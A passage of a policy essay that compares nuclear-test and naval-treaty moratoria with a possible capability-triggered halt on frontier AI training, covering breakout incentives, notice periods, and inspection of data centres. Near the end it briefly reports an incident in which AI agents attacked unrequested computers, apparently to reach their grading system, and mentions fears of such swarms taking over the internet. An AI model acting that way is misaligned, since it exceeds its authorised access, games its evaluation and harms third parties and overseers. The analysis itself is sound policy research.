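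The United States had a similar deadline and let it pass without resuming tests. In 1992 Congress passed a law to phase out American tests. The law allowed up to 15 more before 30 September 1996 to address problems with warhead safety or reliability, and banned testing after that unless another country tested. von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, write that the Clinton administration decided it did not need the 15 tests. It also ignored the last few tests by France and China, which might have given it an excuse to resume.

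France and the United States faced the same approaching treaty and made opposite decisions. One likely reason is that the United States had less to learn from further tests. It has carried out more than half of the world's nuclear explosions, which number at least 2,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

### The moratoria since 2025

The CTBT has never entered into force, because the United States and eight other countries have not ratified it. But according to von Hippel and colleagues, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since 1996, and none of them has signed the treaty. The five nuclear powers that did sign (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have together gone about 150 state-years without an acknowledged nuclear explosion. This is a good record, although nobody knows in how many of those years a government had an opportunity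 to resume testing.

The nuclear testing moratorium came under strain in late October 2025, when President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. It was also unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or only tests of missiles and other delivery systems.

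Trump's reasoning resembled a claim about a window of vulnerability. According to Euronews' *Трамп заявил, что США возобновят испытания ядерного оружия впервые за 30 лет* (2025), he said that China was a distant third in nuclear weapons but would catch up within five years. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior official for arms control, told senators that Russia and China had carried out underground nuclear tests. Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) quotes him as saying that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Moscow and Beijing deny testing. DiNanno added that the government had not decided what any testing programme would look like.

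Independent experts cited in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) thought new tests would make matters worse for the United States, because they expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The Panofsky panel had predicted much the same in 1961.

By mid-November 2026, more than a year after Trump's order, the United States had not openly carried out a nuclear explosion. On 30 September, the NNSA (2026), the American nuclear weapons agency, set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, the agency placed the charge in a large cavity about 300 metres down, because a cavity can muffle the seismic waves from a secret test. Washington had still not made clear whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

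It is unclear how much of this is deliberate restraint. The president may never have wanted full explosive tests. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, also points to substantial opposition in Congress and among the public, but he campaigns for the treaty and may overstate that opposition.

Russia cancelled its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023 but said it would test only if the United States did so first. According to Shorouk News' *موسكو تتوعد بإجراءات مضادة مناسبة في حال إقدام واشنطن على إجراء تجارب*, President Putin said on 5 November 2025 that Russia had no intention of abandoning its commitments but would respond if the United States or another signatory carried out full-scale tests. But Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that Russia and the United States had both threatened to resume testing,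 and that the UN's disarmament chief considered it dangerous even to contemplate doing so.

In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia was still observing its moratorium, according to *МИД* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, was less confident in a statement on 15 November, carried by Москва 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026). He called for strict observance of the moratoria but thought it too optimistic to rule out new tests somewhere in the world, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*.

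Days later, Trump met other leaders at a three-way summit in China. According to Soha's *Ông Trump tiết lộ thỏa thuận đặc biệt với Trung Quốc*, a joint statement promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Trump said an agreement to limit nuclear weapons would be very hard to reach.

Russia's promise not to test first closely resembles the Soviet pledge of 1959. But in 1961 everyone could see who had resumed testing, whereas the present dispute is about explosions too small to identify with confidence. The United States says China carried out one in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. Kimball notes that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations are inconclusive, and that the treaty's short-notice inspections are unavailable until it enters into force. If Washington resumed testing, it could claim to be following China and Russia, while Moscow could claim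 to be following Washington. Khrushchev had to accept in 1961 that he was going first, but a leader today might be able to claim that another country already had.

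## Would an AI halt at a dangerous capability create the same incentive?

A halt triggered by a dangerous capability would probably tempt at least one party to leave. Which party is more tempted depends partly on whether the trailing state must stop where it is or may first catch up to the limit.

### How the trigger would work

The parties to a capability-triggered halt first choose a dangerous capability and a way to test for it. Developers test each new model, perhaps with outside evaluators present. When a model passes the threshold, every party stops training more capable ones, and inspectors check that they have stopped. Training resumes once the parties agree that their safeguards are good enough.

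In 1922 and 1958, governments restricted weapons that all the main parties already had. Under a capability-triggered halt, by contrast, one developer would usually reach the threshold first and know it before anyone else did, so it could postpone the test or report the result late. Unless the agreement required it to delete the model, that developer would also still have the model when the halt began, and its rivals might have nothing comparable.

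Cyber capability shows why the capability that triggers a halt can also be valuable. A model that finds flaws in well-defended software can help a government spy on its rivals, damage their systems and repair its own. In September 2026 OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra model at Critical, the top level on the company's scale of cyber risk. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber tools and, within days, began releasing the model to selected customers.

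The US government had reacted similarly to earlier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures limited who could use the models but did not stop anyone from training better ones. They were one government's decisions about its own companies, so they are weak evidence of how it would behave under a treaty.

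*The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that cyberattacks are already so common that "no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools" and trust others to punish an attacker. This is a better argument against banning such tools than against halting further training, since a halt would let each state keep the models it has. But a government that relies on AI to find software flaws before attackers do would still worry that a rival was secretly training a better model.

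However, AI may not be at its most valuable when the halt is triggered. If AI would otherwise keep improving, the next model would be worth more than the current one, and the temptation to build it could grow as the halt went on. The size of that gain is also uncertain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats the idea that whoever first builds human-level AI wins as a narrative popular in Washington, and it is still an unproven assumption here that such capabilities would give decisive military power.

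### What people have proposed

The best-known recent proposals would not set up a capability-triggered halt in this strict sense. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its trigger is the amount of computation used in training. The treaty would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also ban groups of more than 16 top AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

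This limit would apply from the first day, because developers have already passed it. Scher and colleagues use estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted computation and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared continuing until just short of danger to driving towards a cliff in fog.

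An early limit also gives armed forces less time to come to rely on AI than a halt that waits for a dangerous capability, and Lamberth and Scharre suggest that weapons may be easier to ban before armed forces rely on them. But a limit on computation is easier to get around than one on capability, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Lamberth and Scharre describe a similar loophole from the First World War. Governments had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. MIRI's draft tries to close the loophole in computation limits by restricting AI research as well.

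In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter does not specify what would trigger a slowdown. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports it but stresses that it asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories wanted their government involved because no single laboratory could slow down alone without falling behind its competitors, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarised.

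Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. His plan has no threshold at which everyone stops, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

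In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called for speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors. This comes closer to a capability trigger, since such limits matter only once AI can do much of the research. But he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to reach advanced AI first.

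Two other writers discuss proposals closer to a capability-triggered halt. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, considers a slowdown at agreed risk thresholds the most serious version of the pause argument, and attributes a proposal of this kind to Anthropic. He doubts that it could work, arguing that neither Washington nor Beijing would stop without being able to confirm that the other had stopped too.

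| Proposal | Trigger | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a training run | Ban on the run, with restrictions on research |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | None | Governments develop the tools for a later slowdown |
| Amodei's first essay (September 2026) | None | Outside evaluators, then coordinated limits on pace |
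| Amodei's second essay (November 2026) | AI approaching full self-improvement | Legal speed limits |
| Wagman's pact (September 2026) | Shared warning signs | Enforceable brakes |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI but have announced no limits on training. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that they were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

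Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

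In Shenzhen, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Three days before he met Xi, his administration had tightened export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

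Amir argues that human control over lethal force and a crisis hotline benefit each state whatever its rival does, whereas a freeze benefits a state only if its rival keeps to it. This helps explain why the governments could agree on some things and not others, since all the agreements so far are of the first kind. Some American policy groups want the talks to go further. The Center for American Progress urged the two sides to start discussing the pace of development, though it expected no treaty. IFP recommended that they use the talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

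### Five predictions from the two exits

The best-supported prediction is that preparation would continue during the halt. Soviet designers worked on bombs they could not yet test, American contractors dug tunnels in Nevada, and Japan's navy designed the Yamato before it was free to build her. None of this broke the limits. Under a halt on large training runs, laboratories could keep improving algorithms, collecting data and building data centres unless the agreement also banned those activities.

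If research continued during a long halt, untested ideas would pile up as Soviet bomb designs did, and the first training run afterward might bring a much larger jump in capability than the last one before the halt. The research restrictions in MIRI's plan are meant to prevent this backlog, but Scher admitted that verifying them looked hard and called this one of the plan's weak points.

There is much less evidence for the prediction that a state will leave when its rival would be slowest to respond. The prediction follows from the decision rule, but there is no sign that Khrushchev chose his date because the Americans had dismantled most of their Pacific test site, and a treaty deadline largely set Japan's date.

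AI companies discuss such calculations openly. Anthropic has written of a "window of opportunity" to lock in the American lead, and warned that the window "will not necessarily remain open for long". It proposed tighter control of chips and measures against Chinese copying of American models, so this is not evidence that anyone plans to break a halt. Still, a government that already thought in these terms might naturally ask how quickly its rival could restart.

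A political crisis that had little to do with AI might determine when a country left a halt. The Berlin crisis of 1961 explains the timing of the Soviet tests better than any development in the laboratories does. If an AI halt ended in the same way, the immediate cause might be a dispute over chips, trade or Taiwan, and officials who watched only the data centres could miss it. But this prediction rests on one of the two exits, and the United States faced the same crisis without being the first to test.

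It is harder to say whether the state that is behind would leave first. The weaker party left in both historical cases, but that could easily be a coincidence. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* newspaper complained that Amodei's first essay was an attempt to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from global AI governance. Japanese officers resented the 5:5:3 ratio for similar reasons.

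A halt could handle this inequality in two ways. It could freeze every developer at its current level, which would resemble the naval ratio and give the state that was behind a reason to leave. Or it could set a single ceiling and let that state train models up to it, much like the common upper limit Japan proposed in 1934. A ceiling would be easier for China to accept, but the United States would lose its lead while its own laboratories could not advance, which would give it a window of vulnerability. Amodei has already argued that a slowdown must not allow Beijing to overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

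China might also benefit from a freeze, even if national pride made it reluctant to accept one. It is short of advanced chips, so if the United States would otherwise pull further ahead, a halt would protect China as the naval treaties protected Japan. However, Japan left those treaties despite the protection they gave it.

The last prediction is that a country that breaks a halt might not stay ahead for long. The Soviet Union led for between two weeks and eight months, depending on what counts as an American response, and Japan gained no lead in new battleships. With AI, the length of the lead would depend on how far apart the two countries' capabilities are when the halt begins and how long one of them can hide its work.

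### How long would the lead be?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow closely behind American ones. Following helps them because they can train on the answers of American models (distillation), copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, and buy similar training data for less. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

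Stanford University's AI Index suggests a smaller gap. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to the index as cited in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* (Lee, 2026). A percentage lead in performance does not convert directly into months, but it is a reason to include a case with no gap.

Suppose the halt freezes the United States *G* months ahead of China. One country then breaks out in secret, and the other notices *H* months later and restarts at once. Both work at their pre-halt pace. If the United States needs *T* months to train the next major model, China needs *T* + *G*.

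If the United States leaves the halt, it finishes after *T* months and China finishes after *H* + *T* + *G*, so the American lead is *G* + *H*. If China leaves, it finishes after *T* + *G* months and the United States finishes after *H* + *T*, so the Chinese lead is *H* − *G*. The length of the project, *T*, cancels out of both leads.

| Gap *G* (months) | Time hidden *H* (months) | US lead if the US leaves | China's lead if China leaves |
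|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 0 | 9 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 6.5 | 3 | 9.5 months | None (3.5 months behind) |
| 6.5 | 9 | 15.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 13.5 | 3 | 16.5 months | None (10.5 months behind) |
| 13.5 | 9 | 22.5 months | None (4.5 months behind) |

China therefore gets ahead by leaving the halt only if it can hide its work for longer than the gap. The United States gains from leaving in every row, because it adds its hidden start to its existing lead. So if only the length of the lead mattered, the state in front would have more reason to break out, contrary to what the two historical cases suggest. But it would also have more to lose, since it could stay in front under a freeze.

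The results depend on the assumption that the rival restarts at once. Kennedy waited 62 days after the first Soviet explosion before he ordered preparations for atmospheric tests. A similar delay would improve the departing state's position by two months in every row. A rival that had scattered its engineers or put its chips to other uses would take even longer to restart.

The ceiling Japan would have preferred corresponds to the rows with no gap. If China caught up during the halt, three months of secrecy would benefit both states equally. Each would have as much to fear from the other, which might make the agreement feel fairer but not necessarily more stable.

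### Where the analogy is weak

The calculation measures secrecy in months, but secrecy is the part of the analogy that transfers least well to AI. Rivals could hardly miss an atmospheric nuclear explosion or a battleship under construction, even if they missed the preparations. An AI developer could also hide the result, so a rival might start to respond only after the new model was finished, which would make the warning time negative.

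Large data centres are difficult to hide because they use so much power. Scher points out that a single H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a medium-sized or large town. He thinks small sites would be much harder to find. Seeing a data centre also doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions with an old one.

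Researchers have ideas for telling the difference. The chips could log their own work, but the state that owned them might tamper with the logs. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips, because chips must exchange far more data in a large training run than in ordinary use. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Scher describes all of this as early-stage research.

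Inspection also carries a risk that Khrushchev would have recognised, because a state open enough to prove that it is complying may expose weaknesses its rival could exploit. Lamberth and Scharre cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this trade-off. MIRI researchers accept that checks on data centres might leak sensitive information. A government that used the same buildings for intelligence work would have a particularly strong reason to refuse inspection.

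Japan hid the Yamato's power so well that the ship could not frighten anyone into making concessions. But a state could use a secret cyber model to steal information without admitting that the model existed. A state would therefore have more to gain from a hidden AI breakout than from a hidden battleship.

AI might also speed up its own development, which bombs and battleships cannot do. Suppose the United States had the 9.5-month lead in the table and its new model doubled the speed of its research. Before China matched that model, the United States would do work that would have taken 19 months at the old pace. If China's research speed then also doubled, China would still reach each later milestone 9.5 months after the United States, but the difference in capability at any moment would be about twice as large. A short lead in AI could therefore matter more than the eight months the Soviet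 Union had.

The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain. Amodei wrote in September that self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. He runs one of these companies and has seen evidence that outsiders have not, but he also has a position to argue for. If he is right, estimates that measure the gap in months could soon be out of date.

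Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments owned the bombs and battleships in earlier moratoria. A company might break a halt that its government wanted to keep, and it could expect large profits from doing so. Scher contrasted the roughly $10 billion market for the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments banned in the 1980s with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. The figures measure different things, but AI is clearly the far bigger industry.

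Countries outside a halt could also give its members a reason to leave. The test moratorium survived French explosions in the Sahara because France was far behind the superpowers. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft therefore depends on global enforcement, including action to disrupt forbidden projects if necessary. A treaty limited to the two leaders might gain time, but they would have a growing reason to abandon it together as others caught up.

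### Does a shared danger change the payoff?

Opponents of AI limits have already cited the Japanese case. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks with Beijing but warns against signing anything binding. It argues that when Japan left the Washington treaty in 1934 and began building without restriction, the other navies were organised around limits Japan no longer accepted, and that the treaty had shifted the competition in favour of the party willing to defect.

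The naval record supports this only in part. Britain gave two battleships weaker guns in the hope of a limit that Japan refused. But the limits lapsed for everyone on the same day, and Japan's small gain in relative tonnage could not last because its rival could build much faster. An AI agreement would offer less of this protection if the party that left also had more chips.

R Street's second example, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is more troubling for supporters of a halt. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history. The convention had no inspectors, and a hidden training run is more like a hidden laboratory than a shipyard. R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do. MIRI's limit on computation is an attempt to provide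 such a measure, though it would become less useful as algorithms improved.

Supporters of a halt reply that the danger changes the incentive. Scher argued that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its opponents, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner too. In an essay on the politics of the proposal, MIRI compares the agreement to a wartime coalition. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan.

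The comparison has limits, some of which MIRI concedes. Coalitions formed against a threat last only as long as the threat does, and people can reasonably object that the threat from AI is not yet clear or external. The German army was visibly advancing, while much of the case that superintelligence is dangerous depends on arguments about systems that do not exist.

The earlier decision rule can be extended to include the shared danger. In that invented example, each month of lead was worth 8 points, leaving brought a 25-point penalty, and staying was worth 15 points. A lead of 9.5 months would therefore make leaving better than staying by 76 − 25 − 15 = 36 points. Suppose also that building the forbidden model carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which every state would lose 1,000 points, whoever built it.

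If a government is sure its rival will not build the model, leaving the halt raises the chance of disaster from zero to 10 percent. That is an expected loss of 100 points, so the government stays. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the rival will build the model anyway, it already faces a 7 percent chance of disaster. Assuming a second breakout adds no further risk, leaving adds only 3 percentage points, an expected loss of 30 points, so the government leaves. With these numbers, it leaves once it thinks the chance of the rival breaking out is above 64 percent.

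Fear of disaster sustains a halt only if each side also expects the other to comply. Some people in the industry already expect others to go ahead. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him.

The danger that would justify restraint may also come from a different model than the one that triggers the halt. A cyber model is useful to its owner, so a government could believe every warning about superintelligence and still want to improve its hacking tools again. It would then have to judge how many such improvements it could make before it reached something it could not control. Scher uses the image of a foggy cliff to warn against making this judgment.

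The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 narrows this difference a little. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, apparently while trying to reach the system that graded their work. The incident gave governments a concrete example of useful cyber skills causing problems for the company that built them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

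China's leaders might take that lesson seriously for domestic reasons. Lee argues that Beijing values social stability as much as catching up with the United States, and would want strict controls if AI began to hack state institutions or spread disorder. He cites China's recent safety framework, which emphasises controllable AI, as an early sign. But a government can impose strict controls on its companies and citizens while still building more capable models for itself.

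## Would notice, monitoring or readiness to resume have changed the outcome?

An agreement can reduce the lead a country gains by breaking out, either by giving rivals more warning, through a notice period or inspections, or by letting them stay ready to resume. Better terms would probably not have kept Japan in the naval treaties, because it left even though it had to give two years' notice, could not hide a battleship under construction and faced a rival that could outbuild it. In 1961, better terms might have cut the Soviet lead in atmospheric testing from almost eight months to a few weeks, but only if Kennedy had acted as soon as he was warned.

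### Notice

The Soviet Union gave about two days' notice, compared with Japan's two years. If the moratorium had required four months' notice and the Soviet government had complied after its announcement of 30 August 1961, its first test would have come on 30 December, and the first American atmospheric test would have followed 116 days later instead of 236. Kennedy took 64 days after the announcement to order preparations. If he had ordered them the same day, the Soviet lead would have fallen further, to 52 days.

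With advance notice, though, Kennedy might have taken even longer to act. In September 1961 he was responding to explosions. If the Soviets had only announced that they would resume testing, he would have been tempted to respond with another proposal in Geneva. Britain had similarly spent Japan's notice period hoping for an agreed limit on naval guns.

A government can also use a notice period as a bargaining tool. Khrushchev could have given notice in July 1961, used it to press the West over Berlin, and withdrawn it if he got something in return. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but changed its mind before the notice ran out. It left ten years later. Such a threat is better than a surprise test, but it is also easier to make.

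Governments that intend to test have a reason to give little notice. Kennedy wanted little publicity before the American atmospheric tests of 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and announced the series only 54 days before it began.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice for AI. In the paper's scenario, the NATO countries and China agree to limit the computation used in training. The agreement would last five years while a new organisation worked out when development could safely continue. The parties could then accept its conditions, extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave early only because of extraordinary events.

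The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The members must be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months, while the fastest completed frontier facility took about four months to build.

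Four months is short by diplomatic standards. It falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so roughly seven in ten required more. Some well-known arms treaties require less:

| Agreement | Notice | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | 2 years | Japan left |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea gave notice, took it back, then left |
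| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody left, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear forces) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation without leaving |
| Paris climate agreement | 1 year | The United States left twice |

The main weakness of a notice period, as the Soviet and Russian cases show, is that it binds only a state that formally withdraws. A government that wants surprise can cheat, and one that wants to stop complying immediately can declare a suspension.

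Finke's reasoning also conflicts with the usual purpose of notice, which is to warn the other members. A short notice period lets a member leave quickly when an outsider threatens to overtake it, but it gives the other members just as little warning when that member is the threat. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent, because it had an exit clause and Japan used it.

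Who is released by a notice of withdrawal may matter more. Japan's notice released everyone at the same time, whereas Finke's clause covers individual withdrawal. If the remaining members stayed bound until they gave notice too, and took two months to decide, the first state to leave would gain a two-month head start. A clause that released everyone together would prevent this. In the earlier model of an AI halt, the hidden time *H* would then be zero, and each country would end the halt with the same lead or lag it had at the start.

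### Watching for preparations

Herbert Scoville, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, told Kennedy's senior advisers on 22 November 1961 that Soviet weapons design work had continued vigorously since 1958, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian. He said the logistical preparations had probably begun in the spring of 1961, and the heavy build-up in the north only that July. The build-up, which outsiders had the best chance of seeing, was therefore the shortest of the three stages.

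Earlier warning would still have helped. The table assumes that the logistics began on 1 April and the northern build-up on 1 July, and that the Americans noticed each immediately.

| What warned the Americans | Warning (days) | Soviet lead at Kennedy's actual pace (days) | Soviet lead if he ordered preparations at once (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement (as happened) | 2 | 236 | 172 |
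| The northern build-up | 62 | 176 | 112 |
| Four months' formal notice | 122 | 116 | 52 |
| The first logistics | 153 | 85 | 21 |

The last column is generous, because a president who saw ships and supplies moving north in April could not have been sure they meant tests. Ordering his own atmospheric programme on that evidence might have given Khrushchev the American resumption he was hoping for.

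Seaborg, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, told the same meeting that preparations for renewed testing worried him more than anything else about a treaty. He would have accepted freezing weapons technology where it stood, but he thought the Soviet Union could spend several years under a treaty getting ready and then test again. Bundy asked whether the treaty could forbid such preparations, and the group could not think of a provision that would.

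Kennedy took up the demand in public anyway, calling on 7 February 1962 for inspection and control that would protect the United States against "prolonged secret preparations for a sudden series of major tests" (Kennedy 1962, *The President's News Conference*). He suggested that another round might take the Soviet Union a year or a year and a half.

Even ordinary inspections would have started too late to prevent this. In March 1962, Kennedy's aide Carl Kaysen estimated in *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, March 9* that they could begin about nine to ten months after signature, if the Soviet Union cooperated. The final preparations in 1961 had taken about five months. Later that month, Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, described the power to check on the spot whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion as the most important of all.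 Such checks would catch tests but do little to reveal preparations. The treaty the powers signed in 1963 provided for neither kind of inspection.

An easier way to anticipate a test was to estimate when the Soviet Union would have new designs to try. Scoville thought it had tested everything it had and would need at least six to nine months to have anything new. It resumed atmospheric testing over Novaya Zemlya nine months after its autumn series ended. An intelligence service that can estimate how many untested designs a rival has may be able to judge when the rival will want to test, even if it cannot see the test site.

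Under an AI halt, the equivalent preparations would be spare chips, stored training data and unreleased algorithms. Chips are the easiest to count, but they need not sit idle. Finke expects an agreement to leave companies free to run models at least as powerful as today's, so the data centres would keep serving customers. Their owners could switch them to training without any preparation as conspicuous as the Arctic build-up.

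Inspectors would learn little from stored data, because copies are easy to hide and most have innocent uses. Algorithms most resemble the Soviet bomb designs, because a small team can develop them in modest experiments and its members can remember the results. Inspectors could ask laboratories to declare their findings, but could hardly prove that a declaration was complete.

A known end date would make the problem worse. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare, so the parties might have to tighten the limits while it is in force.

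### After detection

In a 1961 article, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a government from violating an agreement only if it also fears the response, and that a democracy may find it politically hard to respond. The Soviet tests later that year fit his argument. The West detected them, but Khrushchev could reasonably expect it to protest and then test too, and he had been prepared for the Americans to test anyway.

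The 1963 treaty produced a milder example. It banned underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. In January 1965 the United States had evidence of such debris from a Soviet test, gathered by aircraft and ground stations. Secretary of State Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, who denied that any debris had crossed the border. American tests leaked too, and radioactive particles reached Canada after an accident in Nevada in December 1970.

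According to the National Security Archive, the two governments settled into a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise these leaks. In 1974, after unusually large Soviet releases, State Department analysts wanted to send a strong message, but the deputy secretary of state approved only a routine protest. The US government was still testing underground and wanted to avoid public criticism of nuclear testing in general. The leaks gave neither side a military lead, so this leniency is weak evidence of how they would have treated a serious breach.

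Governments in an AI agreement could face the same temptation if companies on both sides ran slightly over the limit. Each might prefer to keep quiet about the other's breaches to protect its own companies or the agreement itself. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That is a weak incentive, given how little the neutral countries did to punish Khrushchev in 1961. Finke mentions a stronger remedy, in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can shut it down, but assumes that it does not exist yet.

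### Readiness to resume

The United States was poorly prepared to resume testing in the autumn of 1961, which limited what it could test as well as how soon. In a letter to Kennedy on 29 November, which the Office of the Historian also published, Seaborg wrote that American laboratories had concentrated during the moratorium on weapons they could trust without testing, so they had fewer bold designs to try. He proposed at least 27 atmospheric tests. His committee had identified five useful experiments at very high altitude, but thought only two could be ready in time.

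It may be hard for a country to keep its test teams on standby while observing a moratorium. Charles Stelle, one of the American negotiators, suggested preparing for tests under a treaty, but Seaborg thought this was not feasible. Bundy agreed that it would be difficult for the United States to prepare for something it had promised not to do.

In the speech that announced the Pacific tests, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962), Kennedy explained the problem with staying ready to resume testing. He said a free country could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories alert in case another nation broke an agreement. His government had studied the idea thoroughly and found it "impossible of execution".

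Less than a year later, when Kennedy paused underground tests in Nevada during treaty talks in January 1963, he claimed in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) that the United States was keeping "the capability and readiness to resume our test program at any time". But this was a short pause in an active programme, and the staff had not yet had time to leave.

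The treaty that August made readiness a lasting policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the understanding that the government would adopt four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of foreign tests. The government began preparing for larger underground explosions the same month, according to the Office of the Historian.

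Much of Kennedy's objection did not apply, because underground tests were still legal and gave the scientists real experiments to work on. The government had to keep only the equipment and sites specific to atmospheric testing on standby. Readiness to resume may therefore protect a partial ban more easily than a complete one, but a partial ban also lets the parties keep improving the weapon.

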